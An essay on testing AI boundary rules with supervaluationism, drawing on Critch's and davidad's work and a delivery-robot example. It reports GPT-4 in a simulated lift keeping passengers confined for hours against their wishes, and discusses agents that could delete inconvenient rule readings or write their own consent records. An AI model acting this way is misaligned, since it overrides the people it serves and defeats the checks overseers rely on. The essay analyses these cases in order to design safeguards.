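# Testing whether a boundary crossing is permitted by checking every admissible sharpening

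## Boundary rules, vague predicates and the three verdicts

Many rules of conduct protect what belongs to a person. They forbid touching someone's body without permission, entering a home uninvited or reading private letters. Their general form is "Do not cross a person's boundary without consent", where a boundary is the line around an agent's body, mind or domain. Most actions clearly keep or clearly break this rule, but some do neither because "crosses the boundary" has no exact limits.

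Philosophers who study vagueness have a method called supervaluationism, which involves taking every acceptable way of making a vague expression precise and finding what holds on all of them. Applied to a boundary rule, this test has three possible verdicts. An action may be permitted on every acceptable way of making the rule precise, forbidden on every one, or permitted on some and forbidden on others.

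### Why some AI safety researchers want rules about boundaries

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and one long-standing problem is deciding what to tell these systems to respect. Nobody has written down human values completely enough for a powerful system to act on them. Writing a rule against crossing boundaries looks easier.

In *«Boundaries», Part 1* (July 2022), Andrew Critch called boundaries "a missing concept from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory". His examples were a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border, each a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings.

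The gap Critch had in mind concerns what happens when a negotiation fails. Standard solutions in bargaining theory, such as John Nash's, depend on a "disagreement point", the pair of payoffs that the two parties get if they reach no deal. Utility theory does not supply one. If a function u describes someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, so no outcome has a natural value of zero. The value of walking away also varies, because each side can affect what the other gets after the talks. A man who makes a threat during a negotiation, for example, may be arrested afterwards as well as losing the deal. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it. Many people can fall back on a home that others leave alone, so a boundary that others respect would help fix the disagreement point, which preferences alone cannot do. Critch labelled this part of the post "research ideas",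 and it outlines a solution but does not yet have a theorem behind it.

He added that by a boundary he did not "just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm". Norms protect boundaries that already exist. For example, in a culture where people do not touch each other unasked, an employee who wants to hug his boss has to ask first, and asking is the protocol for crossing the boss's boundary.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, wanted to use boundaries in a specification that a machine could check. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes a January 2023 comment in which he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite aim for a powerful AI system. He considered it less ambitious than "human values" and less unnatural than corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct it. By August the aim had become part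 of a plan. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposed to keep very capable systems boxed in and to take out of the box only plans that "verifiably satisfy safety criteria that include not violating the natural boundaries of humans".

The hope behind the plan is called the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It conjectures that there is some set of features of how the world unfolds, which people can understand, such that humanity very likely survives if all of them are kept near zero. Boundary violations were to be the main features in this set. Chris Lakin, who compiled the writing on boundaries, described this use of them in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), and davidad replied that it described well his best hope for the hypothesis at the time.

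Davidad never thought boundaries would be enough. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue with Lakin, he agreed that one would have to specify clean water, clean air and a few other things separately. He wanted boundaries to give an exact statement of a few prohibitions: on harming people, on overriding their autonomy and, if the idea could be stretched that far, on shutting them out of cooperation. A commenter on Lakin's compilation illustrated the same limit with a worse case, in which an AI system runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops. People die, although the system has crossed no one's boundary. This case seems to me decisive against any claim that a boundary rule is the whole of safety.

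Much of the plan's original context has since changed. ARIA, the British research agency that funded davidad's programme, announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and widen the programme's mathematical toolkit. Davidad has left the agency, and in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he treated the plan's premise, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, as no longer valid. Neither change affects the question of how to apply a boundary rule when its words are vague.

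### Infiltration

A rule needs some account of what a crossing is. Critch offered one in October 2022, in Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, using information theory. He divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts. V, the "viscera", is the agent's interior. A, the active boundary, is the part of its surface that the interior mainly controls, and so stands for its actions. P, the passive boundary, is the part that the outside mainly controls, and stands for its perceptions. E is the environment, which is everything else. The measure of influence that gets in by the wrong route is

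Infil(φ) = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) )

Here t counts time steps, and φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world. Mut(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the amount in bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the values for all the time steps into a single number, and Critch allows it to be an average, a discounted average or a maximum.

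Infiltration measures how much knowing the state of the environment would help an observer predict the agent's next interior and actions, when the observer already knows its current interior, actions and perceptions. Suppose a fair coin lands on a table. If the agent sees it, the result is in P before it reaches V. The observer already knows P, so infiltration is zero. If somebody writes the result straight into the agent's brain with an electrode, the agent's next inner state holds one bit that the observer could not have predicted from V, A and P, so infiltration at that step is one bit. A matching quantity, exfiltration, measures what leaks from the interior to the outside other than through the agent's actions.

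Infiltration does not capture consent, which Critch treats separately. His example is a pair of paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's own decision process running, and that process opens Bailey's membrane, Alex has crossed the boundary without violating it. In his dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives the human example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, an operation that an overzealous protector of skin would prevent.

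In January 2024, replying to a reader's list of test cases, davidad said that boundaries partition a causal model, which is an abstraction from the physical world, rather than physical space itself. This is stricter than Critch's 2023 description, in which boundaries could separate regions of "physical space" or of an abstract space such as cyberspace. An action pierces a boundary if it makes the causal model predict worse than the best alternative model that has the same variables but allows influences across the boundary. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a person's boundary, although sound waves strike the body, because the model of a person already includes hearing. A noise that damages the ear does pierce it, and walling someone in with concrete probably does too, even if no one touches them, because the model includes their ability to walk to the next street.

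These accounts are far more exact than the everyday word, but they do not remove its vagueness. Infiltration comes in degrees, and Critch requires only that the separation hold approximately. A rule that forbids crossings needs a threshold for how many bits count as a crossing, and the formula doesn't provide one. The result also depends on Agg. If something breaches the separation for one second in a long life, the breach counts in full under a maximum and hardly at all under an average. The choice of the distribution φ matters too, because almost any chunk of the world looks well separated from the rest over histories in which nothing happens to the agent. Fixing the threshold, the aggregation and the distribution gives "crosses the boundary" one exact meaning, but someone else could fix them differently without making a mistake.

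### Borderline cases

A borderline case is one to which a vague predicate neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The predicate here is the boundary predicate, the expression in a rule that specifies when an action counts as crossing a boundary.

A nurse explains the risks of measles to a hesitant patient, who thinks it over and agrees to be vaccinated. Nothing is wrong there. Another nurse tells the patient, falsely, that his employer will hear of it if he refuses, and he agrees. That is a plain breach. In a third case, a doctor raises the subject at three appointments in a row, mentions the patient's grandchildren each time, remarks that everyone else in the street has had the injection, and finally gets a tired "all right, then". The injection is the same in all three cases, but they differ in whether the talk worked through the patient's judgement or bypassed it. In the third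 case, even a full transcript would not settle which happened. It is therefore unclear whether the doctor crossed the boundary around the patient's mind, and so whether the patient's consent excuses crossing the boundary around his body.

The second case is a dinner guest. His hosts invited him, so at nine o'clock he is welcome. If he is still on the sofa the next afternoon, after they have asked him to leave four times, he has crossed the boundary around their home as clearly as someone who broke in. In between, the hosts yawn, mention an early start and begin to stack the plates, but no single minute stands out as the one when he stopped being welcome.

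Work on boundaries already includes such cases. In the January 2024 test cases, davidad answered "Maybe" to whether an advertisement pierces a boundary. He called this a weak point of the concept and asked for additional criteria against psychological harm. A reader of the dialogue with Lakin asked which toxins, and how much of them, one may feed a person before it counts as a violation. The carbon dioxide in one's breath reaches everyone in the room. Putting a little alcohol in a pudding is more doubtful, and putting in a lot is worse, but it is hard to say which gram makes the difference.

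Vagueness differs from ambiguity and from ignorance of the facts. A speaker who uses an ambiguous word can say which meaning he intended, but a host who complains that a guest "overstayed" has no exact minute in mind. Ignorance ends when someone finds out the facts, but a borderline case stays borderline even when everyone knows what time the guest left. Epistemicists dispute the second contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, they hold that every vague word has a sharp limit that we cannot discover. They could still use the test described below, treating each way of making the rule precise as a candidate for the hidden limit.

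Replacing the vague rule with a precise one, such as "guests leave by midnight", is sometimes sensible, but the precise rule no longer means what people meant by overstaying. It also gives bad answers close to the line, since a guest whom the hosts asked to go at ten would not be breaking the rule until twelve. Whoever draws the line has to justify it. Supervaluationism allows one to reason about the rule before anybody has drawn a line.

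### Supervaluationism

The idea goes back to the philosopher Henryk Mehlberg, who proposed in *The Reach of Science* (1958) that a vague statement is true if it holds under every admissible interpretation of its words. In the 1960s Bas van Fraassen worked out the logic for sentences with names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus likes licorice" arguably has no truth value, since there is no Pegasus. But van Fraassen's method counts "Pegasus likes licorice or Pegasus does not like licorice" as true, because it comes out true whether its first part is treated as true or false. In 1975 Kit Fine gave the theory its classic form as an account of vagueness.

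A sharpening, or "precisification", is a way of making a vague predicate precise enough to settle every case. It is admissible if it respects the predicate's clear cases and its fixed connections with other predicates. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible sharpening, and superfalse if it is false on every one. When the guest is a borderline case of overstaying, "he has overstayed" is true on some admissible sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither supertrue nor superfalse, and supervaluationists say that it has no truth value. "Either he has overstayed or he has not" is still supertrue. The approach keeps the theorems of classical logic without settling borderline cases.

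On every sharpening there is some minute at which the guest begins to overstay, so "there is a minute at which he begins to overstay" is supertrue, even though it is not supertrue of any particular minute that he begins to overstay then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt whether someone who asserts that there is a threshold, and then adds that there is not really one, is being candid. They also doubt that being true on every sharpening is the same as being true. The test for boundary rules does not require settling this dispute. To judge an action, one has to know on which sharpenings the rule forbids it, and that question is well defined whatever truth turns out to be.

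### The three verdicts

The test joins two literatures. Its subject comes from the AI safety work on boundaries, and its method from the philosophy of vagueness.

Let S be the set of admissible sharpenings of the rule. Each member s of S settles every case of "crosses the boundary", and it also settles every case of "without consent", since the vaccination showed that consent can be as vague as crossing. An action is forbidden on s if, on s, it crosses the boundary without consent. Otherwise it is permitted on s. No third status exists at this level, because a sharpening decides everything. The verdicts come from looking across the whole of S:

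- An action is super-permitted if, for every s in S, it is permitted on s.
- An action is super-forbidden if, for every s in S, it is forbidden on s.
- An action is indeterminate if there is an s in S on which it is permitted and another on which it is forbidden.

As long as S has at least one member, every action gets exactly one of the three verdicts. The philosopher Susanna Rinard has defended a status much like the third for agents whose probabilities are imprecise.

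Vague words do not always lead to an indeterminate verdict. The surgeon's knife enters the body on every sharpening, but if the patient understood the operation and asked for it, the patient also consented on every sharpening, so the operation is super-permitted. For the guest, suppose S had just three members. His stay becomes a crossing on s₁ as soon as the hosts drop a plain hint, on s₂ when they ask him to go, and on s₃ fifteen minutes after they ask, which gives him time to leave. The hint comes at 10:30 and the request at 11:00. Staying on at 10:00 is super-permitted. At 10:45 it is forbidden on s₁ and permitted on s₂ and s₃, so it is indeterminate. At 11:05 it is forbidden on two of the three but still indeterminate, because the verdict does not depend on how many sharpenings fall on each side. By 11:30 it is super-forbidden.

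An action that is not super-forbidden is not necessarily super-permitted, though the two are easy to confuse. On any single sharpening, whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Across the whole set, however, an action avoids being super-forbidden if even one sharpening permits it, and every indeterminate action meets that condition. Two programmers might both claim to have built the test into a household robot, one by blocking whatever is super-forbidden and the other by allowing only what is super-permitted. The first robot would still be on the sofa at five past eleven, while the second would have left by half past ten.

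The second programmer has adopted the strict requirement that an agent act only in ways that are super-permitted. Her robot's departure does not show that staying would have been wrong, because "not super-permitted" is likewise weaker than "super-forbidden". At half past ten, she can say only that, on at least one admissible reading of the rule, the robot would have been intruding if it had stayed.

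## Listing the sharpenings and ruling out the inadmissible ones

The first step in the test is to write down the rule and list every question it leaves open. "Do not cross a person's boundary without consent" leaves open at least four: which variables belong to the agent, how much influence on them amounts to a crossing, over what period that influence is measured, and what counts as consent. A sharpening is one complete set of answers, detailed enough to decide every case. Answering only three of the questions makes the rule less vague but does not produce a sharpening.

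The question about variables is difficult because a sharpening has to settle the number of boundaries as well as their edges. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez (2023), in *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects*, illustrate this with deserts. A region may plainly contain two deserts although nobody can say exactly where either one ends. If the two merge and a little moisture later returns to the valley between them, it also becomes unclear whether there are two deserts or one. Boundaries around people raise both problems. A passer-by's personal space has no exact edge, and a father with a baby in a sling might have one such space or two.

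### A robot on the pavement

A delivery robot that shares a pavement with passers-by has a rule not to intrude on anyone's personal space without consent. The passers-by have clearly not consented, so only "intrude" needs sharpening. On the sharpening (d, t), the robot intrudes if it stays closer than d metres to a person for more than t seconds. If d can be 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 and t can be 1, 3 or 5, there are 12 sharpenings. These values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not measurements of how people feel about robots.

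A pair of numbers still does not decide every case. The answer also depends on whether distance is measured from the robot's casing or its centre, and whether the clock restarts when the robot briefly backs off and returns. In this example, distance means the shortest gap between robot and person, and the clock resets to zero whenever the gap reaches d. Another reading could add the separate visits together, so that a robot that repeatedly came in for nine-tenths of a second would soon count as intruding. Keeping both ways of counting time would double the list to 24. Each further question with two possible answers would double it again, and ten such questions alone give 1,024 combinations. Many of these combinations will make no sense, so the next step is to decide which to exclude.

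### Completeness, clear cases and connections

The standard constraints on sharpenings come from Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). In Fine's terms, a specification gives each simple sentence, such as "The robot is intruding", the value true, false or indefinite. A specification is complete when it contains no indefinite values, and ordinary logic then applies to it unchanged. Making a specification more precise can turn "indefinite" into "true" or "false", but it must never turn "true" into "false" or the reverse. An admissible sharpening therefore decides every case and leaves the clear cases as they were.

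All 12 robot sharpenings meet both conditions. A robot that waits three metres away for ten seconds clearly does not intrude, and one that stands 20 centimetres from someone's face for a minute clearly does. The 12 sharpenings classify both cases correctly. The pair (3.5, 1) would count the first robot as intruding, and (0.1, 5) would count the second as not intruding. Neither pair makes "intrude" more precise, because each gets a clear case wrong.

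An admissible sharpening must do more than keep the clear cases. Fine gives the example of an artificial word, "nice", for whole numbers. A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and nothing else is specified. Each of 13, 14 and 15 can go either way, so there are eight ways to complete the word. Now suppose we add that any number greater than a nice number is also nice. This rules out, for example, the completion in which 13 and 15 are nice but 14 is not. Four completions remain, in which the nice numbers start at 13, 14, 15 or 16. The added sentence is a penumbral connection because it holds among the borderline numbers even though none of them is clearly nice.

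Boundary rules contain connections of the same kind. If a certain approach counts as too close, a closer one does too, and if staying for a certain time counts as lingering, staying longer does too. Fine calls connections between the borderline cases of a single predicate internal. For example, if Herbert is to count as bald, so must a man with fewer hairs. In *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, Roberts defines an allowable sharpening as one that includes every clear case, excludes every clear non-case and keeps to the order of better and worse examples. The robot's 12 sharpenings meet this demand automatically because each is a pair of thresholds. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a formalisation of the theory in the proof assistant Lean, also treats the sharpenings of adjectives that come in degrees as thresholds.

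Connections between different predicates need more care, and they are Fine's main reason for considering whole sharpenings. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both compound sentences join two indefinite sentences, so a rule that uses only the values of the parts must give them the same value. They differ because no way of sharpening the vocabulary makes the blob both pink and red, but some ways make it both pink and small.

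The persistent doctor of the previous section shows why this matters for rules about consent. Both "crosses" and "consent" were unclear in his case, and sharpening them separately gives four combinations. In one, the talk bypassed the patient's judgement but his agreement was valid. In another, the talk was ordinary persuasion but his agreement was invalid. Both questions depend on whether the talk worked through the patient's judgement, so the list should keep only the two combinations in which the answers match.

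A similar link applies to the robot, between the vague expressions "too close" and "too long". People who claim a wide space around themselves plausibly also forgive short entries into it, because otherwise they could not walk down a busy street without constant complaint. So a wider radius should go with a longer allowance. Fine's only condition for admitting a sharpening is that it must itself make all the penumbral truths true. "A wider radius goes with a longer allowance" compares one sharpening with another, so (1.2, 1) considered alone can neither obey nor break it. The link therefore has to be a fixed pairing that each candidate can pass or fail by itself. Here, a radius of 0.5 or 0.8 metres goes with one second, 1.0 metres with three seconds and 1.2 metres with five.

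| Radius | 1 second | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | kept | out | out |
| 0.8 m | kept | out | out |
| 1.0 m | out | kept | out |
| 1.2 m | out | out | kept |

Four sharpenings remain: (0.5, 1), (0.8, 1), (1.0, 3) and (1.2, 5). Among the original 12, (1.2, 1) was the strictest, since any intrusion under one of the others was also an intrusion under it. The most lenient was (0.5, 5), since any intrusion under it was also an intrusion under all the rest. Checking those two was therefore enough to determine which actions all 12 permitted and which all 12 forbade. The link removes both, and none of the four that remain is stricter than all the others, so an action has to be checked against each of them.

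### What "admissible" means

Fine's constraints specify what an admissible sharpening must do, but philosophers disagree about what an admissible sharpening is. Fine himself regards vagueness as a "deficiency of meaning". He holds that a predicate has an actual meaning, which helps to settle what it clearly does and doesn't apply to, and a potential meaning, which consists of the possibilities for making it more precise. Anyone who understands the word has grasped both. Fine compares a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. On this view, (0.8, 1) is admissible if it is part of the potential meaning of "intrude", and nobody has to decide to admit it. But Fine's formal theory leaves admissibility undefined, as a primitive, and he gives no procedure for working out what the possibilities are.

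His picture also requires the meaning of a vague word to be incomplete. *Vagueness, response-dependence and rule-following* (2005) points out that the idea of admissible sharpenings presupposes this conception of vagueness, which the paper associates with Gottlob Frege. Somebody who thinks that "intrude" already has a complete, though vague, meaning will wonder what the sharpenings are supposed to complete.

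In 1996 Fodor and Lepore turned this doubt into an objection to supervaluationism. Jones explains their reasoning in *On Supervaluations, Meaning and Consequence*. What a word applies to depends on its meaning as a matter of conceptual necessity, so a word that applies to different things is a different word. On this view, a programmer who studies (0.8, 1) learns about a precise predicate that is also spelled "intrude" and learns nothing about intruding.

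Jones replies that if the facts that determine a word's meaning leave some cases unsettled, deciding those cases changes nothing the meaning had fixed. A sharpening changes the subject only if it overturns a settled case, and the requirement to keep the clear cases already rules that out. He thinks this reply is unavailable to Fine and to Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in a book in 2000. Both identify truth with truth on all sharpenings, and Jones takes this to mean that the meanings are fully specified after all, with the sharpenings as part of the specification. The charge seems harsh on Fine, who says outright that vague meanings are deficient, but it does bring out what Keefe's position involves. If the sharpenings together fix when a sentence is true, no single one has to give the word's meaning, and a defender can answer Fodor and Lepore by saying that the meaning belongs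 to the whole set.

Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, credits a reply along these lines to Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, and shows that much depends on what a sharpening is taken to be. One option treats each sharpening as a precise language. People who say "intrude" then speak a cluster of these languages, because their habits never singled one out, and a statement is supertrue if it is true in all of them. The more popular option, which Fine takes, keeps one language and gives it many precise interpretations. Speakers' usage should have selected one interpretation but did not fully do so, and a statement is supertrue if it is true however the selection is completed. For a simple language, the two options give the same results under certain conditions.

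Varzi draws another distinction that matters more for the objection. On one view, the vague language is its cluster of sharpenings, so examining the sharpenings of "intrude" is examining "intrude", and the complaint about changing the subject loses its force. On the other, the vague language comes first, and the sharpenings are what people would get by replacing or refining its words. The complaint is stronger on this view, but Fine's potential meaning still offers an answer, because the ways a word could become precise are facts about that word.

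It may also be unrealistic to expect anyone to make a whole language precise. Varzi allows for limited sharpenings, which cover only the words in the statement under discussion. The boundary test needs only these, since a robot's designer has to sharpen "intrude" and perhaps "consent" but not "bald". Varzi also mentions predicates that may have no admissible sharpening. His example, from work with John Collins, is "rationally obliged to take the money", applied to a game in which players take turns deciding whether to take the money on the table or leave it. The trouble seems to be that if both players knew the exact round at which the obligation began, the player who moved just before it would have a reason to take the money first, and that would move the line to an earlier round. Limits set in distance or seconds on a pavement do not have this problem, but a rule about how hard one may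 push in a negotiation could well have it, since each side would adjust to a line that both could see.

The word "roughly" raises a different objection. Eklund (2001), in *Supervaluationism, vagueifiers, and semantic overdetermination*, calls such expressions vagueifiers and argues that supervaluationists can deal with them only by accepting serious drawbacks. In the rule "stay roughly a metre away", for example, the speaker adds "roughly" to avoid an exact limit. If a designer then reads the phrase as "between 0.9 and 1.1 metres", it is odd to say that the designer has completed the speaker's meaning, because the designer has removed vagueness that the speaker added deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that "noonish" does not mean "within ten minutes of noon" or name any other exact interval.

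A supervaluationist might answer that a sharpening does not have to be a synonym. No single interval means the same as "roughly a metre", but a family of intervals, none of them preferred, may come close. Varzi's limited sharpenings supply a fallback, since we can still sharpen the other words when a few resist sharpening. But if "roughly" is in the rule and has no sharpenings, the rule has none either, and the test cannot be applied. It would be wiser to put the tolerance on the list of open questions. The test largely survives Eklund's own alternative. He proposes that vague words have too many meanings, where supervaluationists think they have too little meaning, and he says that his analysis preserves the main virtues of their theory. A designer who agrees with him can still collect the acceptable ways of applying "intrude" and check an action against each of them, though the explanation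 of why there are several would be different.

Other philosophers deny that agreement among sharpenings establishes truth. In *Vague, So Untrue*, Braun and Sider (2007) defend the old view, accepted by Frege, that one must eliminate vagueness before applying notions such as truth and implication. Even on their view, one can sensibly ask whether the robot intrudes on (0.8, 1), because that version of the rule is not vague, and the test involves only questions of that kind.

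Fine later gave up the view that made his 1975 paper famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, since 2020 he has held that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases taken together and never to one case in isolation. He now denies that, for all the cases in a series at once, each either falls under the predicate or does not, because that claim implies a sharp cut-off somewhere in the series. The claim is true on every complete sharpening. Timothy Williamson has objected that the alternative logic Fine proposes rules out even more innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic, a well-known rival to classical logic. The boundary test can be used without settling this dispute. It uses sharpenings as precise rules to compare an action with, and a designer who lists four sharp cut-offs does not have to believe that "intrude" has one of its own. Jones describes a general position of this sort,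 on which supervaluation is a tool for reasoning about vague language and leaves the nature of vagueness open. On this position, Fine's marginal notes no longer explain why a given sharpening belongs in the set, so the designer has to give a reason for each.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

Under the strict requirement, a single sharpening is enough to stop an action, so the choice of sharpenings matters. Suppose the robot rolls past a woman at one metre per second, 0.7 metres away at the closest point. If we treat both as points, it is within 1.2 metres of her for about 1.9 seconds, within a metre for about 1.4 and within 0.8 metres for about 0.8. Ten of the original 12 sharpenings permit this, but it is an intrusion on (1.0, 1) and (1.2, 1), so a robot under the strict requirement could not make an ordinary pass. The link between radius and allowance removes both of these, and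 all four remaining sharpenings permit the pass.

Contrived versions can get onto the list too. One might agree with (0.5, 1) on six days of the week and with (1.2, 1) on Tuesdays. It decides every case, it keeps the clear ones, and on any given day a closer approach is never better than a more distant one. The pairing of radius with allowance excludes it, because on Tuesdays it joins 1.2 metres to one second. But a designer who had not thought of that pairing would have no reason to exclude this version, which would be enough by itself to stop the robot from passing the woman on a Tuesday. A version that switched to (1.2, 5) on Tuesdays would obey the pairing all week, so it would not be excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an even worse kind, in which a long band of borderline cases gets random verdicts that no short rule could capture. Contrived versions can also be too lenient,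 and a single lenient one can keep an obvious intrusion from being super-forbidden.

Tuesday rules can be ruled out by stating a connection that everybody takes for granted: if two approaches differ only in the day of the week, either both are intrusions or neither is. Much of the work of ruling out sharpenings consists of stating connections so obvious that no one thought to mention them. Simplicity is safer as a reason for suspecting random bands than as a reason for removing sharpenings from the list. The Encyclopedia says that people judge ways of making a word precise by their simplicity, conservativeness and fruitfulness, but that the best balance of these sometimes turns a clear case into a clear non-case. That can be acceptable to somebody who wants a new and better word, but admissible sharpenings have to keep the clear cases.

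Ruling out too many sharpenings produces the opposite error. Suppose the designer finds five seconds an untidy allowance and drops (1.2, 5), which leaves (0.5, 1), (0.8, 1) and (1.0, 3). The robot then parks 1.1 metres from a man waiting for a bus and stays there for ten minutes. None of the remaining sharpenings counts this as an intrusion, so it is now super-permitted. Whether it intrudes was an open question before, and the designer settled it by deleting the one sharpening that disagreed, without learning anything new about personal space. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, users of a vague word don't have this kind of discretion, so a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it.

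Fine's paper suggests a way to check for missing sharpenings. Under his Resolution condition, an indefinite simple sentence can become either true or false as the language grows more precise. So every borderline case should count as a crossing on at least one listed sharpening and as no crossing on at least one other. If people who know all the facts still find a case unclear, but every listed sharpening gives the same answer, the list is incomplete. The designer can check the disputed cases one at a time, and the case of the man at the bus stop would immediately show that (1.2, 5) is missing.

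The same check can count against the link that reduced 12 sharpenings to four. That link excludes the view of anyone who wants 1.2 metres kept clear and resents even a two-second entry. If such a person is using "intrude" competently, the robot's pass by the woman was a borderline case, the link was never a penumbral connection, and the set of four is too narrow. If competent speakers would tell him that he has misunderstood the word, the link was already part of its meaning. Sometimes they will disagree about what to tell him, because "admissible" may itself be vague, as Fine allowed in 1975. The link can be stipulated in an invented example, but a company with robots on real pavements would have to say what evidence it had for dropping the other eight sharpenings and who authorised it to do so.

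## Who fixes the set of sharpenings

Whoever controls the list of sharpenings has power over the verdicts. Deleting a sharpening can make an indeterminate action super-permitted or super-forbidden, but it cannot change a settled verdict as long as at least one sharpening remains. Adding a sharpening can make a settled verdict indeterminate but cannot settle an indeterminate one. Under the strict requirement, anyone who wants the robot to have more freedom therefore gains from a shorter list, and anyone who wants to restrain it gains from a longer one.

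### The agent and the owner of the boundary

Letting the robot fix its own list of sharpenings would be quick, since it is on the spot, has the measurements and cannot consult the rule's author at every kerb, but it may have a motive to drop some of them. If it is early for a delivery and would like to wait 1.1 metres from the man at the bus stop, it benefits from deleting (1.2, 5), the only one of its four sharpenings that forbids this. It does not have to cheat to do so, because any reason a designer can give for dropping a sharpening is also available to a robot that stands to gain from accepting it.

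*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a close parallel in an AI agent that handles credit. One of the agent's rules forbids it to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. Checking the field can't enforce this rule, because the agent writes the field and the check would show only what the agent had recorded. Rhodes's procedure therefore excludes from automation any check that relies on something the agent can write. A list of sharpenings that the agent can write is unreliable for the same reason.

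An agent can also get the set of sharpenings wrong when it has nothing to gain. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple in the lift insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and stayed put. It acknowledged that imprisonment can be interpreted as harm, but judged this harm smaller than the danger outside. After sixteen imaginary hours, with one passenger crying, it was still keeping the doors shut. (According to the paper's introduction, the model eventually let them out, but the printed dialogue ends with the couple inside.) Shutting the doors was forbidden on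 a sharpening of "harm" that covers confinement, which the model had itself brought up. It could have called the action super-permitted only by deleting that sharpening.

A safer arrangement lets the agent add sharpenings but not delete them. Under the strict requirement, adding sharpenings never gives the agent new permissions. Under the laxer policy of blocking only what is super-forbidden, the agent could gain permissions by adding one very lenient sharpening, so it should not be able to add sharpenings either.

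If the person whose boundary it is controlled the list of sharpenings, she could turn permitted acts into forbidden ones without limit. She looks like a more natural authority because she knows what she minds and the rule already gives her a say through consent, but consent only turns forbidden acts into permitted ones. With control of the list, a man could declare that his personal space is fifty metres wide and so forbid everyone else from using the street he is standing in. A politician could declare that criticism crosses the boundary around his mind. Two neighbours could each count the other's presence next door as a crossing, and then neither would be permitted to go home. Owners can also exclude too much from the list, since someone who is tired or frightened may agree that nothing done to her counts as a crossing.

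Fine's constraints require the owner to keep the clear cases, which rules out the fifty-metre zone and leaves her little to choose. She gains nothing by picking a strict sharpening from the admissible ones, because under the strict requirement the robot already has to satisfy them all. She can only release it from some of them, which amounts to consent. So she keeps a great deal of power over particular actions, but somebody else has to draw up the list of admissible sharpenings.

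### The author and ordinary usage

The author of a rule knows what it was for and can draw a line before anyone knows who will benefit from it. People can also hold the author to account, at least when the author is a legislature. But authors often have no exact limit in mind, as when a host complains that a guest overstayed, and they may leave the limit open on purpose. Vague drafting can help a bill pass, because each legislator can vote for the meaning he prefers. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), by O'Herlihy and Català of the discussion site Reddit, describes the site's rules as vague by design. They argue that very specific rules create loopholes, while vaguer ones can cover situations nobody foresaw.

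When an author did mean something definite, others need a record of it. Legislatures leave drafts and debates, but He et al. find nothing similar in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Asking more people to write the principles has not made them more exact. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The proposals included that AI should always be "intensely honest" and always take people's feelings into account, and one of the principles was "Choose the response that is most acceptable". A public vote can give a rule legitimacy without settling which readings of it count. The author may also be an interested party, as the robot's maker is.

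As a way to fix the sharpenings, ordinary usage has an advantage over the agent, the owner and the author because no single party controls it. It also supplies the clear cases, since a case is clear when competent speakers who know the facts agree about it. Usage leaves borderline cases open, but that is no objection to relying on it, because the test needs several sharpenings.

It is hard to find out what usage is. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an American insurance case about whether fitting an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". The judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It gave a plain yes to some prompts and the opposite to others, with a tidy explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to the assumption that there is one correct answer for a reliable model to find, whereas other critics of such experiments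 mostly complain that the models are unreliable. They think a judge should set out the competing definitions and publicly defend a choice among them.

Contradictory answers from the model could help someone compile a list of sharpenings, because they may show that "landscaping" has a borderline case here. They may equally show only that the model is sensitive to phrasing. Supporters of the method also praise it for approximating the majority's reading, which is a poor way to compile the list. A majority reading leaves out the sharpening of people who keep a wider distance than most of their neighbours, and those people may be competent speakers.

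### Courts and precedent

Courts have several advantages that the other candidates lack. They hear both sides of an actual case, publish their reasons and answer to higher courts. Under *stare decisis* they follow earlier rulings, so the limits of a word become more definite over time and in public. They can also decline to set those limits. He et al. mention the American doctrine that lets a court strike down a law, usually a criminal one, that is too vague to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement.

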